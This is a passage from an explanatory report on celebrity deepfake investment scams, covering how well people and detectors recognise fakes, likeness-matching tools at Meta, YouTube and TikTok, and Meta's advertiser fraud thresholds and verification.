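Participants in this study also answered an unusual question. They decided whether the person in a clip was, for example, Barack Obama, rather than whether the clip was real or fake. Somebody could answer yes because the face looked like Obama's, without considering whether the video was genuine. The software may also make better fakes of famous people because it has more footage of them to learn from.

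For fraud, the greater readiness to say yes matters more than the small gain in accuracy. A viewer who wrongly rejects a real video of Lewis loses very little, while one who accepts a fake may lose thousands of pounds.

### What a viewer's judgement is worth

Recognition rates measure how often fakes look fake, but a viewer wants to know how likely an advert is to be fake, given how it looks. Lewis and colleagues give a version of Bayes' theorem that connects the two.

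Suppose a viewer sees 1,000 celebrity adverts, half of them fake, and judges them as well as the DF26 volunteers judged their clips.

- Of the 500 fakes, 52.6 per cent (263) look fake and the other 237 look real.
- Of the 500 real adverts, 76 per cent (380) look real and the other 120 look fake.

Of the 617 adverts that look real, 237 are fake, so an advert that looks real has about a 38 per cent chance of being fake. Of the 383 adverts that look fake, 263 are fake, so the chance for these is about 69 per cent.

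Before watching a video, a viewer should assume a 50 per cent chance that it is fake. A convincing picture lowers that chance only to 38 per cent, which is still far too high to send money.

The assumption that half of the adverts are fake is arbitrary, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of adverts that are fake | Chance of a fake if it looks real | Chance of a fake if it looks fake |
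| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6% | 20% |
| 50% | 38% | 69% |
| 90% | 85% | 95% |

Nobody seems to have measured what share of celebrity investment adverts are fake. If it is close to 90 per cent, viewers would do better to distrust all of them than to study each one.

The result also depends on how convincing the fakes are. If half of the videos were fake and viewers recognised them at the rates in the first presidential experiment, only 13 per cent of the videos that looked real would be fake. With LTX 2.3's animated frames, the figure would be 49.6 per cent, so viewers would learn almost nothing from looking at the video.

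### How detectors work and why new generators defeat them

A passive detector is usually a neural network that developers train on thousands of images or videos labelled real or fake. Training adjusts the network until its scores separate the two groups. Developers don't specify which features it should use, so it may rely on any difference between the groups, such as a faint seam around a swapped face or even the way one group of files was compressed. Some detectors score individual frames and average the results. Others, known as temporal detectors, also use changes between frames, such as flicker.

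This training explains why detectors often fail on new generators. Face swaps and lip-syncs alter part of a real recording, which can leave a mismatch between the altered part and the rest. Pasternak and colleagues point out that a wholly fabricated video has no such mismatch, because the generator creates the face, neck and background together. It may leave other traces, but a detector trained only on altered faces has not been trained to find them.

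Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces. The table gives each detector's AUC on CelebDF++ fakes and on DF26 fakes.

| Detector | Method | AUC on CelebDF++ | AUC on DF26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DFD-FCG | Temporal | 0.943 | 0.498 |
| PwTF-DVD | Temporal | 0.923 | 0.631 |
| GenD-PE | Frames | 0.899 | 0.697 |
| GenD-CLIP | Frames | 0.852 | 0.542 |
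| GenD-DINO | Frames | 0.826 | 0.547 |
| DFD-HR | Frames | 0.816 | 0.635 |
| FSFM | Frames | 0.796 | 0.526 |
| Effort | Frames | 0.787 | 0.440 |
| ForAda | Frames | 0.756 | 0.566 |

DFD-FCG, the best detector on the older kind of fake, did no better than guessing on DF26. A good score on one collection is therefore a poor basis for choosing a detector for another.

The detector Effort did worse than guessing on Grok Imagine clips. Its AUC was 0.136, so it rated a random Grok clip as less suspicious than a random real clip about 86 per cent of the time. Reversing its verdicts would help only if the user knew which generator the fraudster chose, which is rare, because the reversed detector would do worse than guessing on clips that HunyuanVideo 1.5 made from descriptions, where Effort scored 0.688.

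GenD-PE did best on DF26. When the researchers set its threshold so that it misjudged real and fake clips at the same rate, that rate was 35.9 per cent. It was therefore right about 64 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the student volunteers would be if shown equal numbers of real and fake clips.

People and software tended to fail on different clips. The volunteers found Grok Imagine the easiest generator to recognise, while eight of the nine detectors scored below 0.5 on it. All nine scored above 0.6 on the LTX 2.3 clips, which the volunteers could not tell from real footage, and DFD-HR reached 0.838. The software must have used traces in those clips that people cannot see.

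This suggests that people and detectors could do better together. In Groh and colleagues' experiment, people's accuracy rose from 66 to 73 per cent when they saw a detector's prediction and could change their answers. Firc and colleagues improved a detector by having the person on camera make random gestures, but that only works live.

### Training on newer fakes

Shykula and colleagues also tested whether newer training data would help by retraining GenD-PE on the 71 real official statements in DF26 and the fakes that HunyuanVideo 1.5 had animated from the statements' first frames. On the other two types of scene, its AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.968 for Grok Imagine and from 0.766 to 0.956 for Veo 3.1, although its new training data included no clips from either generator. Much of the original failure therefore came from outdated training data, which developers can replace.

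The improvement was uneven. The retrained detector was no better on Kling 3.0, another commercial generator, and its AUC on LTX 2.3's animated frames fell from 0.865 to 0.670. When the researchers trained it on LTX 2.3 instead of HunyuanVideo, its average across all generators fell slightly below the original's. Nobody can yet predict which generator's clips will make the best training data. The researchers used the commercial generators through a service whose terms forbid training on those clips, so they could retrain only on clips from the freely available generators.

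Shykula and colleagues made all the fakes in DF26 themselves, so none had circulated online. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of real and fake video that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, mostly on social media. Three freely available video detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.63 on this material, compared with between 0.87 and 0.96 on the collections used in their original papers. The best of six commercial video detectors scored 0.79 and classified 78 per cent of the videos correctly.

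Retraining helped here too. After training on 60 per cent of the collection, the best free detector reached an AUC of 0.82 on the rest, slightly above the best commercial product. Chandra and colleagues suggest that commercial products' advantage may come mainly from better training data.

These videos are probably harder than average, because people tended to submit the ones they could not judge themselves. But *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which reviews several such tests, reports that audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes found the same gap between laboratory and real-world performance.

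*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result, from a competition with 337 participants. The organisers blurred, compressed and otherwise degraded images of faces, as can happen when people repost them or fraudsters try to hide evidence. The winning detector had an AUC of 0.917 on 1,000 images that no competitor had seen. Its makers had adapted a large general-purpose vision model to recognise fakes.

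The competition used only still photographs cropped around a face, and all of the fakes were face swaps or transferred expressions. The result shows that detectors can cope with poor image quality when the general type of fake is known, but not how the winner would perform on a generated scene like those in DF26.

### Real footage in fraudulent adverts and AI in honest ones

Many fake endorsements contain mostly genuine footage. The simplest type puts a cloned voice over real pictures, so a visual detector that classifies the video as real is correct about the pictures. Chandra and colleagues labelled these dubbed videos as real for this reason, and even their trained staff sometimes confused them with lip-syncs.

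A lip-sync alters the picture only around the mouth. Volunteers in the DF26 study watched clips without sound, so they could not check whether the lips matched the words. They identified 45.3 per cent of the clips made with the lip-sync tool LatentSync as fake, and 82.6 per cent of those made with another tool, Diff2Lip.

Fraudsters can also insert a few seconds of fake video into a longer real report. Suppose 10 seconds of a 60-second advert are fake, and a detector scores 32 evenly spaced frames. About five of those frames will come from the fake part. If the detector gives each of those five a score of 0.9 and each of the other 27 a score of 0.1, the average is 0.225, and the advert passes as real even though the detector classified every frame correctly.

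Developers can reduce this problem by giving more weight to the most suspicious parts. One team in the NTIRE competition divided each image into patches, and part of its system used only the top-scoring 10 per cent. But a few odd patches in a genuine image can then cause a false alarm.

Chandra and colleagues also found that the detectors' accuracy was 31 per cent lower on videos that mixed real and fake faces than on other videos. A fake news report could easily have this mixture, with a real presenter introducing a fake politician.

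Software can examine the voice separately. The best commercial audio detector in the same study had an AUC of 0.93, but that figure may be too high because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. Background music, which a fraudster can add to an advert at almost no cost, reduced the retrained audio detectors' accuracy by 18 percentage points, mostly because they missed more fakes.

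Even a perfect deepfake detector would identify altered media, not fraud. Lovato and colleagues note that people also make deepfakes to entertain or to show off the technology. A company might, with its director's consent, use AI to translate her speech and match her lips to the new language. A detector should flag that video as altered, but it would not flag a scam advert that combines a genuine photograph of Martin Lewis with an invented quotation. Whether an advert is fraudulent depends on whether the person agreed to appear and whether the offer is honest, which the image or video alone does not show.

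False alarms are also a serious problem when a detector screens large numbers of adverts. Suppose that one video advert in 1,000 contains a deepfake, and that a detector misjudges 10 per cent of real videos and 10 per cent of fakes. No commercial video detector in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* was that accurate. Among a million adverts, it would catch 900 of the 1,000 fakes but also flag 99,900 real videos, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. A platform could use the scores to decide which adverts its staff should check first, but it could not safely block every advert the detector flags.

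### Advice to look for odd lips or blinking

Guides to deepfakes often tell people to watch the lips or count the blinks. Infrequent blinking was a useful clue in some early face swaps because their makers trained the software on photographs, and people seldom publish photographs with their eyes shut. Newer generators learn from video, in which people blink normally.

A clear fault, such as a mouth that moves when the voice is silent or a hand that passes through a microphone, is still a strong reason to distrust a video. But it is dangerous to assume that a video without visible faults is real. The makers of adverts can discard any take with a fault, and the LTX 2.3 clips show that some fakes have no faults that people can see.

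The advice can also make people suspicious of real videos. Poor lighting, heavy compression or a bad connection can blur a genuine speaker's mouth. The DF26 volunteers rejected almost a quarter of the real clips, although the researchers had removed those with obvious technical faults.

People may recognise fakes from the face as a whole rather than from small faults. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* supports this by citing evidence that people do worse when the face is upside down or partly hidden. Somebody who concentrates on the eyelids may therefore miss a more general impression that something is wrong.

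Pasternak and colleagues object to giving everyone the same list of clues, because people differ in what they can see and hear. Their deaf participants concentrated on the mouth, while those with cochlear implants paid more attention to the shape of the face. The implant users recognised 90.8 per cent of face swaps but only 77.5 per cent of lip-syncs.

Taking more time does not seem to help viewers who are unsure. The DF26 volunteers typically spent 8.7 seconds on wrong answers and 6.5 on correct ones, probably because difficult clips take longer to judge. The difference therefore does not show that careful viewing causes mistakes.

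Practice with feedback is more promising than a list of clues. Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65.1 per cent in experiments that tried to improve detection, including with training and help from software. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.2 per cent for similar experiments with faces. If a viewer recognised real and fake adverts equally well at 65.1 per cent, and half of the adverts were fake, about 35 per cent of those that looked real to the viewer would still be fake. For the untrained DF26 volunteers, the figure was 38 per cent.

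## How platforms search for copied faces and voices

Platforms can search adverts and videos for a particular person's face without first deciding whether the footage is real. Software compares each face on screen with pictures of the person, much as a phone recognises its owner. A deepfake of Martin Lewis has to look like him, so better fakes should be easier to match, whereas passive detectors tend to become less accurate as fakes improve. Face matching also works on still photographs and on real footage with a cloned voice.

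However, a match shows only whose face is on screen. Lewis also appears in genuine clips, so somebody still has to decide whether he agreed to the video. Meta makes this decision itself, while YouTube and TikTok first show the video to the person who seems to appear in it.

### How Meta checks an advert

Meta runs automated classifiers on every advert on its platforms. According to Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access*, the classifiers check the text, images and video for signs that the advert breaks the company's rules. Meta uses face matching only if the classifiers flag the advert as a possible scam and it shows a public figure at risk of celeb-bait.

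The software then turns the face in the advert into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams* explains that the company also makes embeddings from the public figure's profile photos and other photos on their profiles. Two pictures of one person should produce similar lists even if lighting and expression differ, so the software treats two faces as the same person's if their lists are close enough. Meta suggests that public figures have at least one photo of themselves alone, presumably so the software doesn't link a friend's face to their name.

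After finding a match, Meta checks whether the advert is using the face to deceive people, sometimes by having a member of staff look at it, and blocks the advert only if it is a scam. A bank's real campaign with a footballer should therefore still run even if the classifiers flagged it. Meta uses a separate threshold to decide whether to ban the advertiser.

Face matching cannot help with adverts that the classifiers miss. If the classifiers flag 60 of every 100 celeb-bait adverts and the later checks block 90 per cent of those, Meta blocks 54 and lets 46 through. Of those 46, 40 never reached face matching, so even perfect matching would raise the number blocked only to 60.

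Fraudsters can get past the classifiers by cloaking, which means showing a platform's reviewers a harmless page and sending everyone else to the scam. Engadget's *Meta sues advertisers in Brazil and China over 'celeb bait' scams* reports that cloaking has at times hindered Meta's review, and that the company says it has improved its detection.

Meta also compares the profile pictures on suspicious accounts with those of public figures. It extended this check to the EU, the UK and South Korea in September 2025. The check could catch an account that asks for donations with a pastor's portrait as its profile picture, but probably not one that uses a church logo instead and shows the pastor only in its videos.

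### Who is enrolled with Meta

Meta began testing the system with a small group of celebrities in October 2024. It then enrolled more public figures whom fraudsters had impersonated, and told them they could opt out. When Meta extended the system to the UK and the EU in March 2025, it enrolled public figures there only if they opted in. The system protected nearly 500,000 people worldwide by September 2025 and more than 500,000 by February 2026.

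These totals do not show how many of the people are in the UK or the EU, where celebrities must opt in and those who miss Meta's notification stay unprotected. Under an opt-out rule, they would be enrolled unless they declined.

### What Meta's results show

Meta says that face recognition more than doubled the volume of celeb-bait adverts it could detect and remove in testing. If Meta compared results on the same adverts with and without face recognition, the older methods must have caught fewer than half of them. Meta does not say how many adverts it tested or how many it still missed, so the detection rate could have risen from 10 to 21 per cent, or from 45 to 95 per cent.

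Meta also says that user reports of celeb-bait adverts, as a share of all advert views, fell by 22 per cent worldwide in the first half of 2025. Meta had introduced several measures against these adverts by then, so face recognition may account for only part of the fall.

The number of reports depends on how many scam adverts people see and how often they recognise and report them. Suppose one advert view in 1,000 is of celeb-bait and viewers report 1 per cent of those. Meta then receives 10 reports per million advert views. If fraudsters switch to more convincing videos, celeb-bait could grow to 1.1 views in 1,000 while viewers report only 0.71 per cent of it. Reports would fall by 22 per cent, to 7.8 per million, although people were seeing 10 per cent more scam adverts.

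There is no evidence that this happened, and the 22 per cent may reflect real progress. But reports to Meta, like those to the ASA, don't include the fakes that nobody suspects, which are the most successful ones.

People who do spot a scam may also find it hard to report. In December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect its users from scam adverts and had not provided adequate tools for reporting such adverts (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Inadequate tools would explain a fall in reports only if they had become worse, but they do mean that the reports cover only part of what people noticed.

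The Commission also found that millions of scam adverts had been viewed billions of times in the EU. Meta can still contest that finding, which covers scams of every kind and so does not measure how well face matching works. A better test would be to draw a random sample of advert views, ask the celebrities shown whether they had agreed to appear, and repeat this every few months.

### How YouTube's likeness detection works

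YouTube calls its system likeness detection. People who enrol must submit a government-issued identity document and a short selfie video, which YouTube can take up to five days to verify. It makes a template from the selfie video and the person's own uploads, and this template serves the same purpose as Meta's embedding.

The software searches each new upload once for faces that match an enrolled person's template. It does not search older videos (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). A celebrity who enrols after discovering a fake must therefore find any earlier copies by hand.

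YouTube shows matches in a private list, which the enrolled person can filter by number of views. The list also shows YouTube's estimate of whether AI made the video, according to TechSpot. The person, or a manager or editor of their channel, watches the video and can request its removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright request or leave it up.

The software also lists genuine clips. YouTube will not remove these under its privacy rules, but the person can make a copyright request if someone reposts their own footage. This could help someone like Mike Schmitz if impostors repost his real sermons.

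YouTube's staff decide on each privacy request. They consider factors such as whether the video is realistic, whether it is labeled as synthetic, and whether it is parody. Music Business Worldwide's *You can now make takedown requests for AI-generated YouTube videos* lists another factor, whether a public figure appears to endorse a product. Making a video private does not count as removing it, because the uploader could easily make it public again, as Engadget's *New YouTube policy lets you request the removal of AI-generated content* explains.

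People could already ask YouTube to remove AI fakes before likeness detection existed. The tool adds a search for those fakes. Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice-president, said in Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) that the technology would "scale that protection".

### YouTube's extensions in 2026

Jimmy Donaldson, the YouTuber whose face fraudsters used for the fake iPhone giveaway, was among the first creators to test the tool in 2025. That October, YouTube began offering it to members of its Partner Program, who can earn money from their videos.

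In March 2026, YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to a pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists. It would not say who was in the group, even when reporters asked about Donald Trump, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). Entertainers became eligible in April. They do not need a YouTube channel, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026), and talent agencies can also use the tool.

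In May, YouTube announced that it would open the tool to all creators aged 18 or over. According to Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026), the company counts almost any eligible user as a creator. The tool is still experimental and not available in every country.

YouTube's likeness detection originally matched only faces. In September, Macdonald (2026) described voice matching as an extra layer to make matches more accurate, in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*. Reports differ on the timing, as Stout says in *Made on YouTube 2026* that voice matching would come later. If voice matching only supports a face match, the tool will still miss a clone of Martin Lewis's voice played over pictures of banknotes.

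On 4 December, YouTube began rolling out a separate search for AI imitations of singing voices. Waleed Diab, who runs its recorded music business, writes in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026) that the artist chooses whether to request removal. This search is of little use against fake endorsements, because the celebrity in them almost always speaks rather than sings.

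### Claims that block a video

Since August 2026, a match can also lead to a "likeness claim", which can stop everyone from watching the video. The uploader receives an email and can dispute the claim. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, lists four grounds for a dispute:

- the person gave explicit consent
- the video is parody, satire or in the public interest
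- nobody altered the video or made it with AI
- the person named in the claim does not appear in it

A fraudster could falsely claim consent, but YouTube could then ask for a release or check with the celebrity. The announcement does not say how long a review takes.

A likeness claim does not count as a strike against the uploader's channel. This is reasonable for an honest creator who misjudged what counts as parody, but it also lets a fraudster who loses one video post another from the same channel. YouTube can still act under other rules, such as its *Impersonation policy*, which forbids using someone's AI-generated face or voice to suggest falsely that they authorised a channel's content, even if the video is labelled as AI.

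### TikTok's test and launch

TikTok began testing a similar tool with some American creators in July 2026. The creators had to take a live selfie and show an identity document to Jumio, an outside verification company, according to Net Influencer's *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube’s Playbook on Deepfakes*.

In November, TikTok announced a gradual worldwide launch of its deepfake detection tool for politicians and accounts with many followers. CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) links the timing to the 2027 elections in Europe. *TikTok dévoile deux nouveaux outils de détection d’IA générative* (Phelippeaux, 2026) reports that only a handful of creators had access at first.

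TikTok's tool lists possible matches for the enrolled person, who can report them to the company's safety staff. It also sends notifications about suspicious accounts and videos, according to Kitson (2026) in *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*. These notifications could lead to faster reports if the person would otherwise check the list only occasionally.

### How the three systems compare

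| | Meta | YouTube | TikTok |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who acts first | Meta, through its classifiers | The enrolled person or their team | The enrolled person |
| Paid adverts | Covered | Not specified | Not specified |
| When a fake comes down | When Meta confirms both the face and the scam | After a successful request or a blocking claim | After staff act on a report |
| Who can enrol | Public figures at risk of celeb-bait | Adults in countries where the tool is available | Politicians and large accounts, with few enrolled so far |

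Meta's system suits paid adverts best because it does not have to wait for the celebrity to act. YouTube says it searches "newly uploaded videos" but does not say whether these include paid adverts. If they do not, a celebrity could have every fake on the list removed while fraudsters continued to show others as adverts.

None of the three companies appears to have published how long a fake typically stays up under its system. On YouTube, the delay includes at least the time until the enrolled person checks the list and the time YouTube then takes to decide. If a celebrity's assistant checks the list once a day and YouTube takes another 24 hours, a fake uploaded at a random time stays up for 36 hours on average, longer than the few hours the fake Musk streams needed.

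A longer list lengthens the delay. If software finds 200 possible matches a day and each takes a minute to judge, the assistant needs more than three hours to review them. Filtering by views lets the assistant start with the videos that have reached the most people, but by then those videos have probably done much of their damage.

### Who is left out

Meta protects public figures, so the head of a local food bank probably does not qualify, even if hundreds of donors know her face. She could enrol with YouTube if she knew about the tool and was willing to submit her identity document. TikTok requires a large following, which may exclude people who are famous elsewhere, such as Schmitz, who has no verified account there.

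A person without a Facebook or Instagram profile has no photos there for Meta to compare. YouTube has removed this obstacle for entertainers, and a spokesman told The Verge that anybody could use its deepfake detection tool, according to Engadget's *YouTube's AI deepfake detection tool is now available to all creators*. The usual instructions still begin in YouTube Studio, where creators manage their channels.

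YouTube normally accepts privacy requests only from the person concerned, but PhoneArena's *You can now ask YouTube to remove AI videos faking your face* lists exceptions for people who have died, children and people without access to a computer. A widow could therefore ask YouTube to remove a fake of her husband, but she would first have to find it herself, because he cannot film the selfie needed to search for copies of his face.

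The first-party rule also means that a viewer who recognises a fake Martin Lewis can report the video as a scam but cannot make a likeness request on his behalf.

### Parody and authorised adverts

Politicians could use face matching to find and suppress videos that mock them. YouTube says detection does not guarantee removal, and its *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* says the company protects parody and satire, including when they criticise world leaders. This protection depends on staff judging correctly, and a fraudster could add a few jokes to a fake investment advert and call it satire. Checking whether the video asks for money or leads to a trading site would settle many such cases.

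Meta's requirement that the advert be a scam gives parody more protection, because a comedian who imitates Starmer without selling anything should pass. It also protects authorised adverts, which a rule that blocked every match would stop. Meta acknowledges that celebrities appear in many legitimate adverts.

YouTube deals with authorised videos mainly through disputes, so an honest uploader may have to prove consent after a claim has blocked the video. Social Media Today points out that claims can affect creators' earnings. A company could avoid some disputes by telling the celebrity's team about the video in advance, but this would not prevent mistaken claims over lookalikes.

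### False matches

The chance of a false match rises with the number of people each face is compared with. Suppose software wrongly matches two people once in every million comparisons. If it compares one face with 500,000 enrolled people, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^500,000, or about 39 per cent. If it first narrows the search to ten people, perhaps by using names in the advert, the chance falls to about one in 100,000.

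The error rate is only illustrative, and Meta does not make clear in its description how many public figures it checks each face against. A false match also matters less on Meta than the 39 per cent suggests, because Meta blocks the advert only if it is also a scam. On YouTube, the enrolled person can usually see that the face is somebody else's and leave the video up. If they file a claim anyway, the uploader can dispute it on the ground that the claimant does not appear in the video.

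Developers can reduce false matches by requiring the faces to be more similar, but the software will then miss more true matches. Fraudsters may try to exploit this by blurring the picture or shrinking the celebrity's face into a corner. Viewers still have to recognise the celebrity, which limits how much fraudsters can alter the picture, but people may recognise a familiar face in a picture too poor for the software.

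### Biometric privacy

A face embedding can identify someone for life, and unlike a password, a face is hard to change if the data leaks. The strongest privacy concern is about people who never enrolled, because the software has to examine many of their faces to find the few that did.

Meta says it may briefly process other people's images but does not store that data. It deletes the facial data from an advert immediately after the comparison, whether or not there is a match. It keeps a public figure's embedding for 12 months and then makes a new one from the same photo, unless the person deletes the photo or withdraws permission. The company says it uses these embeddings only to detect scams.

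People may doubt that Meta will always keep to this limit. In June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had quietly put inactive face-recognition code into its AI app, and Meta soon removed the code (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta walks back facial recognition in Meta AI app*). A week later, Meta was still assuring the public that it was taking "a thoughtful approach" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta continues to deflect concerns about facial recognition features*). The code was for a different product, so it is not evidence that Meta misused the celebrities' data.

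YouTube scans the faces of everyone in a new video, including children, and says it immediately discards the data on anyone who has not enrolled. It adds that the tool cannot identify those people because it has no face templates for them. For people who have enrolled, YouTube stores the selfie video, legal name and face template for up to three years after they last signed in, but deletes this data if they leave. It does not use the data to train Google's generative AI without their consent.

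Phelippeaux reports that TikTok does not store personal information from its tool, to limit data collection. Creators still have to trust Jumio with a selfie and an identity document.

Meta scans fewer bystanders' faces because it checks only adverts that already look suspicious. YouTube's broader search can find fakes that no scam classifier would flag, but it requires scanning the face of everyone who appears in a new video.

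## Ad review, advertiser identity and legal liability

Face matching can identify the person in an advert, but somebody must still find out whether that person agreed to appear. A platform can often avoid this question by judging the advertiser. If an account opened yesterday sends viewers to an unlicensed trading site, the platform can refuse its adverts whether or not a video of Martin Lewis in them is real. Better deepfakes do not weaken this check, because it does not rely on finding faults in the video.

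### When Meta bans an advertiser

Most public knowledge of how Meta judges advertisers comes from internal documents that Reuters described in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects the articles. According to the documents, Meta's automated systems estimate the chance that an advertiser is committing fraud, and the company bans the advertiser only if that chance is at least 95 per cent. Probable scammers below that level can keep advertising but pay higher prices.

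In late 2024, Meta's staff estimated that the company showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, meaning adverts with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. Meta also projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. The $16 billion includes revenue from adverts for illegal casinos and banned medical products, and neither revenue figure separates out fake endorsements.

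Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the revenue estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, and said that Meta later arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to give. Meta's managers used the original estimate for planning, and aimed to cut the share from 10.1 per cent to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025 and 6 per cent by the end of 2026.

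Advertisers could often keep running adverts after Meta caught them. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, and some of the biggest spenders kept their accounts despite more than 500 strikes. In April 2025, staff found that an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister had run $250,000 of scam cryptocurrency adverts. "Current policies would not flag this account!" one of them wrote. Stone said Meta removed the adverts for other reasons.

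### What a 95 per cent threshold lets through

Suppose a platform sorts 5,500 advertisers into four groups by their estimated chance of fraud, and the estimates are accurate:

| Estimated chance of fraud | Fraudsters | Honest advertisers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 97 | 3 |
| 80% | 160 | 40 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 2% | 100 | 4,900 |

The numbers in this example are invented, and Meta has not published real ones. At a threshold of 95 per cent, the platform bans 97 of the 457 fraudsters, about one in five, and wrongly bans three honest businesses. At 75 per cent, it bans 257 fraudsters, more than half, but also 43 honest businesses. At 40 per cent, it bans 357 fraudsters and 143 honest businesses. Each time the platform lowers the threshold, it catches more fraudsters but bans more honest businesses for each additional fraudster caught.

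The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *H* be the harm from leaving a fraudster in place, *C* the harm from banning an honest business, and *p* the chance of fraud. A ban does more good than harm if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). For that fraction to equal 0.95, *C* must be 19 times *H*. A platform that bans only when the chance of fraud is at least 95 per cent is therefore acting as if one wrongful ban were as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in place.

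That is hard to defend for investment adverts. A wrongly banned shop may lose weeks of sales, but it can appeal, while the average victim in the leaked call-centre records lost more than $8,000, and one advertiser can defraud many people. The formula also leaves out any option between banning an advertiser and doing nothing. A platform could pause the adverts and ask for identity documents, which would harm an honest business much less than a ban, so it could reasonably do this at a far lower threshold.

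Reuters reports that in the first half of 2025 the Meta team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost the company more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this was a projection and not a hard limit. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts that carried a higher legal risk, such as those falsely claiming to represent a public figure. The $135 million was about 4 per cent of that sum, and it also had to cover revenue lost when the team blocked honest adverts by mistake.

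### Charging suspects more

Advertisers on Meta compete for space in an automated auction. If the system flags an advertiser for suspected fraud with less than 95 per cent certainty, Meta applies a "penalty bid", which means the advertiser must pay more to win. Stone said tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

The Consumer Federation of America (2026), which is suing Meta, argues that under this policy the company makes more money from riskier advertisers. Meta does earn more from each advert it sells to them, but suspected advertisers also win fewer auctions, and the slight fall in revenue that Stone describes suggests that Meta lost more than it gained.

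A surcharge probably discourages investment fraudsters less than other fraudsters, because their profits are larger. The leaked call centres paid marketers roughly $1,000 for each person who made a deposit. If a marketer spends $300 on adverts to find one depositor, a 50 per cent surcharge cuts the profit from $700 to $550, which is still a high return. The same surcharge could ruin someone selling fake perfume for $40.

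### Advertiser verification and its cost

Advertiser verification means checking the legal identity of whoever pays for an advert. In 2025, buying most adverts on Meta required only a user account, which anyone could open with a name, a date of birth and an email address or phone number. A banned fraudster could open another. Verification makes bans harder to evade and gives the police a name to start from, but it doesn't establish that the advertiser's offer is genuine.

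Meta has checked the identity of American political advertisers since 2018. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90 per cent of them. According to Meta's documents, 55 per cent of its 2024 advertising revenue came from verified sources, while Stone gave a figure of 70 per cent in December 2025. The share of advertisers who are verified could be much lower than the share of revenue, because large companies spend the most and Meta offers to verify some of them.

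Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted at least $20 for each one, but Stone said Meta turned the company down because its process took too long. Meta's staff also thought that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to 4.8 per cent of total revenue, which would have been $7.9 billion in 2024. Some of that revenue would come from fraudsters, but the documents do not show how much.

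According to the documents, Meta could have introduced verification in any country within six weeks but decided to do so only where the law required it. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall regulators and said verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools.

### Rented, stolen and invented identities

Stone's second point is correct, because a fraudster can advertise under somebody else's identity. The easiest way may be to rent an account. Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies. These share their accounts with smaller agencies, which serve clients Meta never deals with. Meta gives these accounts extra protection by letting adverts that its software flags keep running until a person has reviewed them, which can take days.

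In November 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tested this system with adverts that promised a return of 10 per cent a week. He used his real name and told three agencies that he wanted to break Meta's rules. All three accepted him, for a fee of $30 or less and a share of his spending. The adverts reached more than 20,000 people and brought in over three dozen enquiries, and Horwitz told those who enquired that he was a reporter. In an earlier test without an agency, Meta's systems had shut down a flagged advert immediately.

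Horwitz's experiment shows how little a new identity can cost. A marketer who earns $1,000 from one depositor could pay for more than 30 such accounts. The experiment did not test Meta's face matching, because the adverts showed no celebrity.

Fraudsters can also steal an account. A hacker took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to boast about cryptocurrency profits. She estimates that her friends and colleagues sent Meta more than 100 reports. Meta took over a month to take the account offline, and by then at least five people had lost money, one of them C$40,000. These were ordinary posts, not ads, but a thief who takes over a verified advertiser's account can advertise under the identity check its owner passed. The YouTube channel that somebody renamed "Tesla" also kept its verification tick.

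Advertisers can also invent an identity. Consultants whom Meta hired to study the Chinese market found that advertisers used AI to generate false documents in case Meta asked for proof. Other advertisers had a company behind them, such as Beijing Tengze Technology, which was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers. More than half of its adverts broke the rules on deceptive practices. When Reuters looked for its headquarters, it found that the registered address did not exist. The company might still have passed a check that required only a company registration.

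A fraudster can get around advertiser verification by borrowing one poorly protected account that has already been verified. To stop fraudsters from advertising through agencies, a platform would have to verify both the agency that places an advert and the client it is for.

### Results in Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. It extended the rule to all advertisers the next year and threatened Meta with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied.

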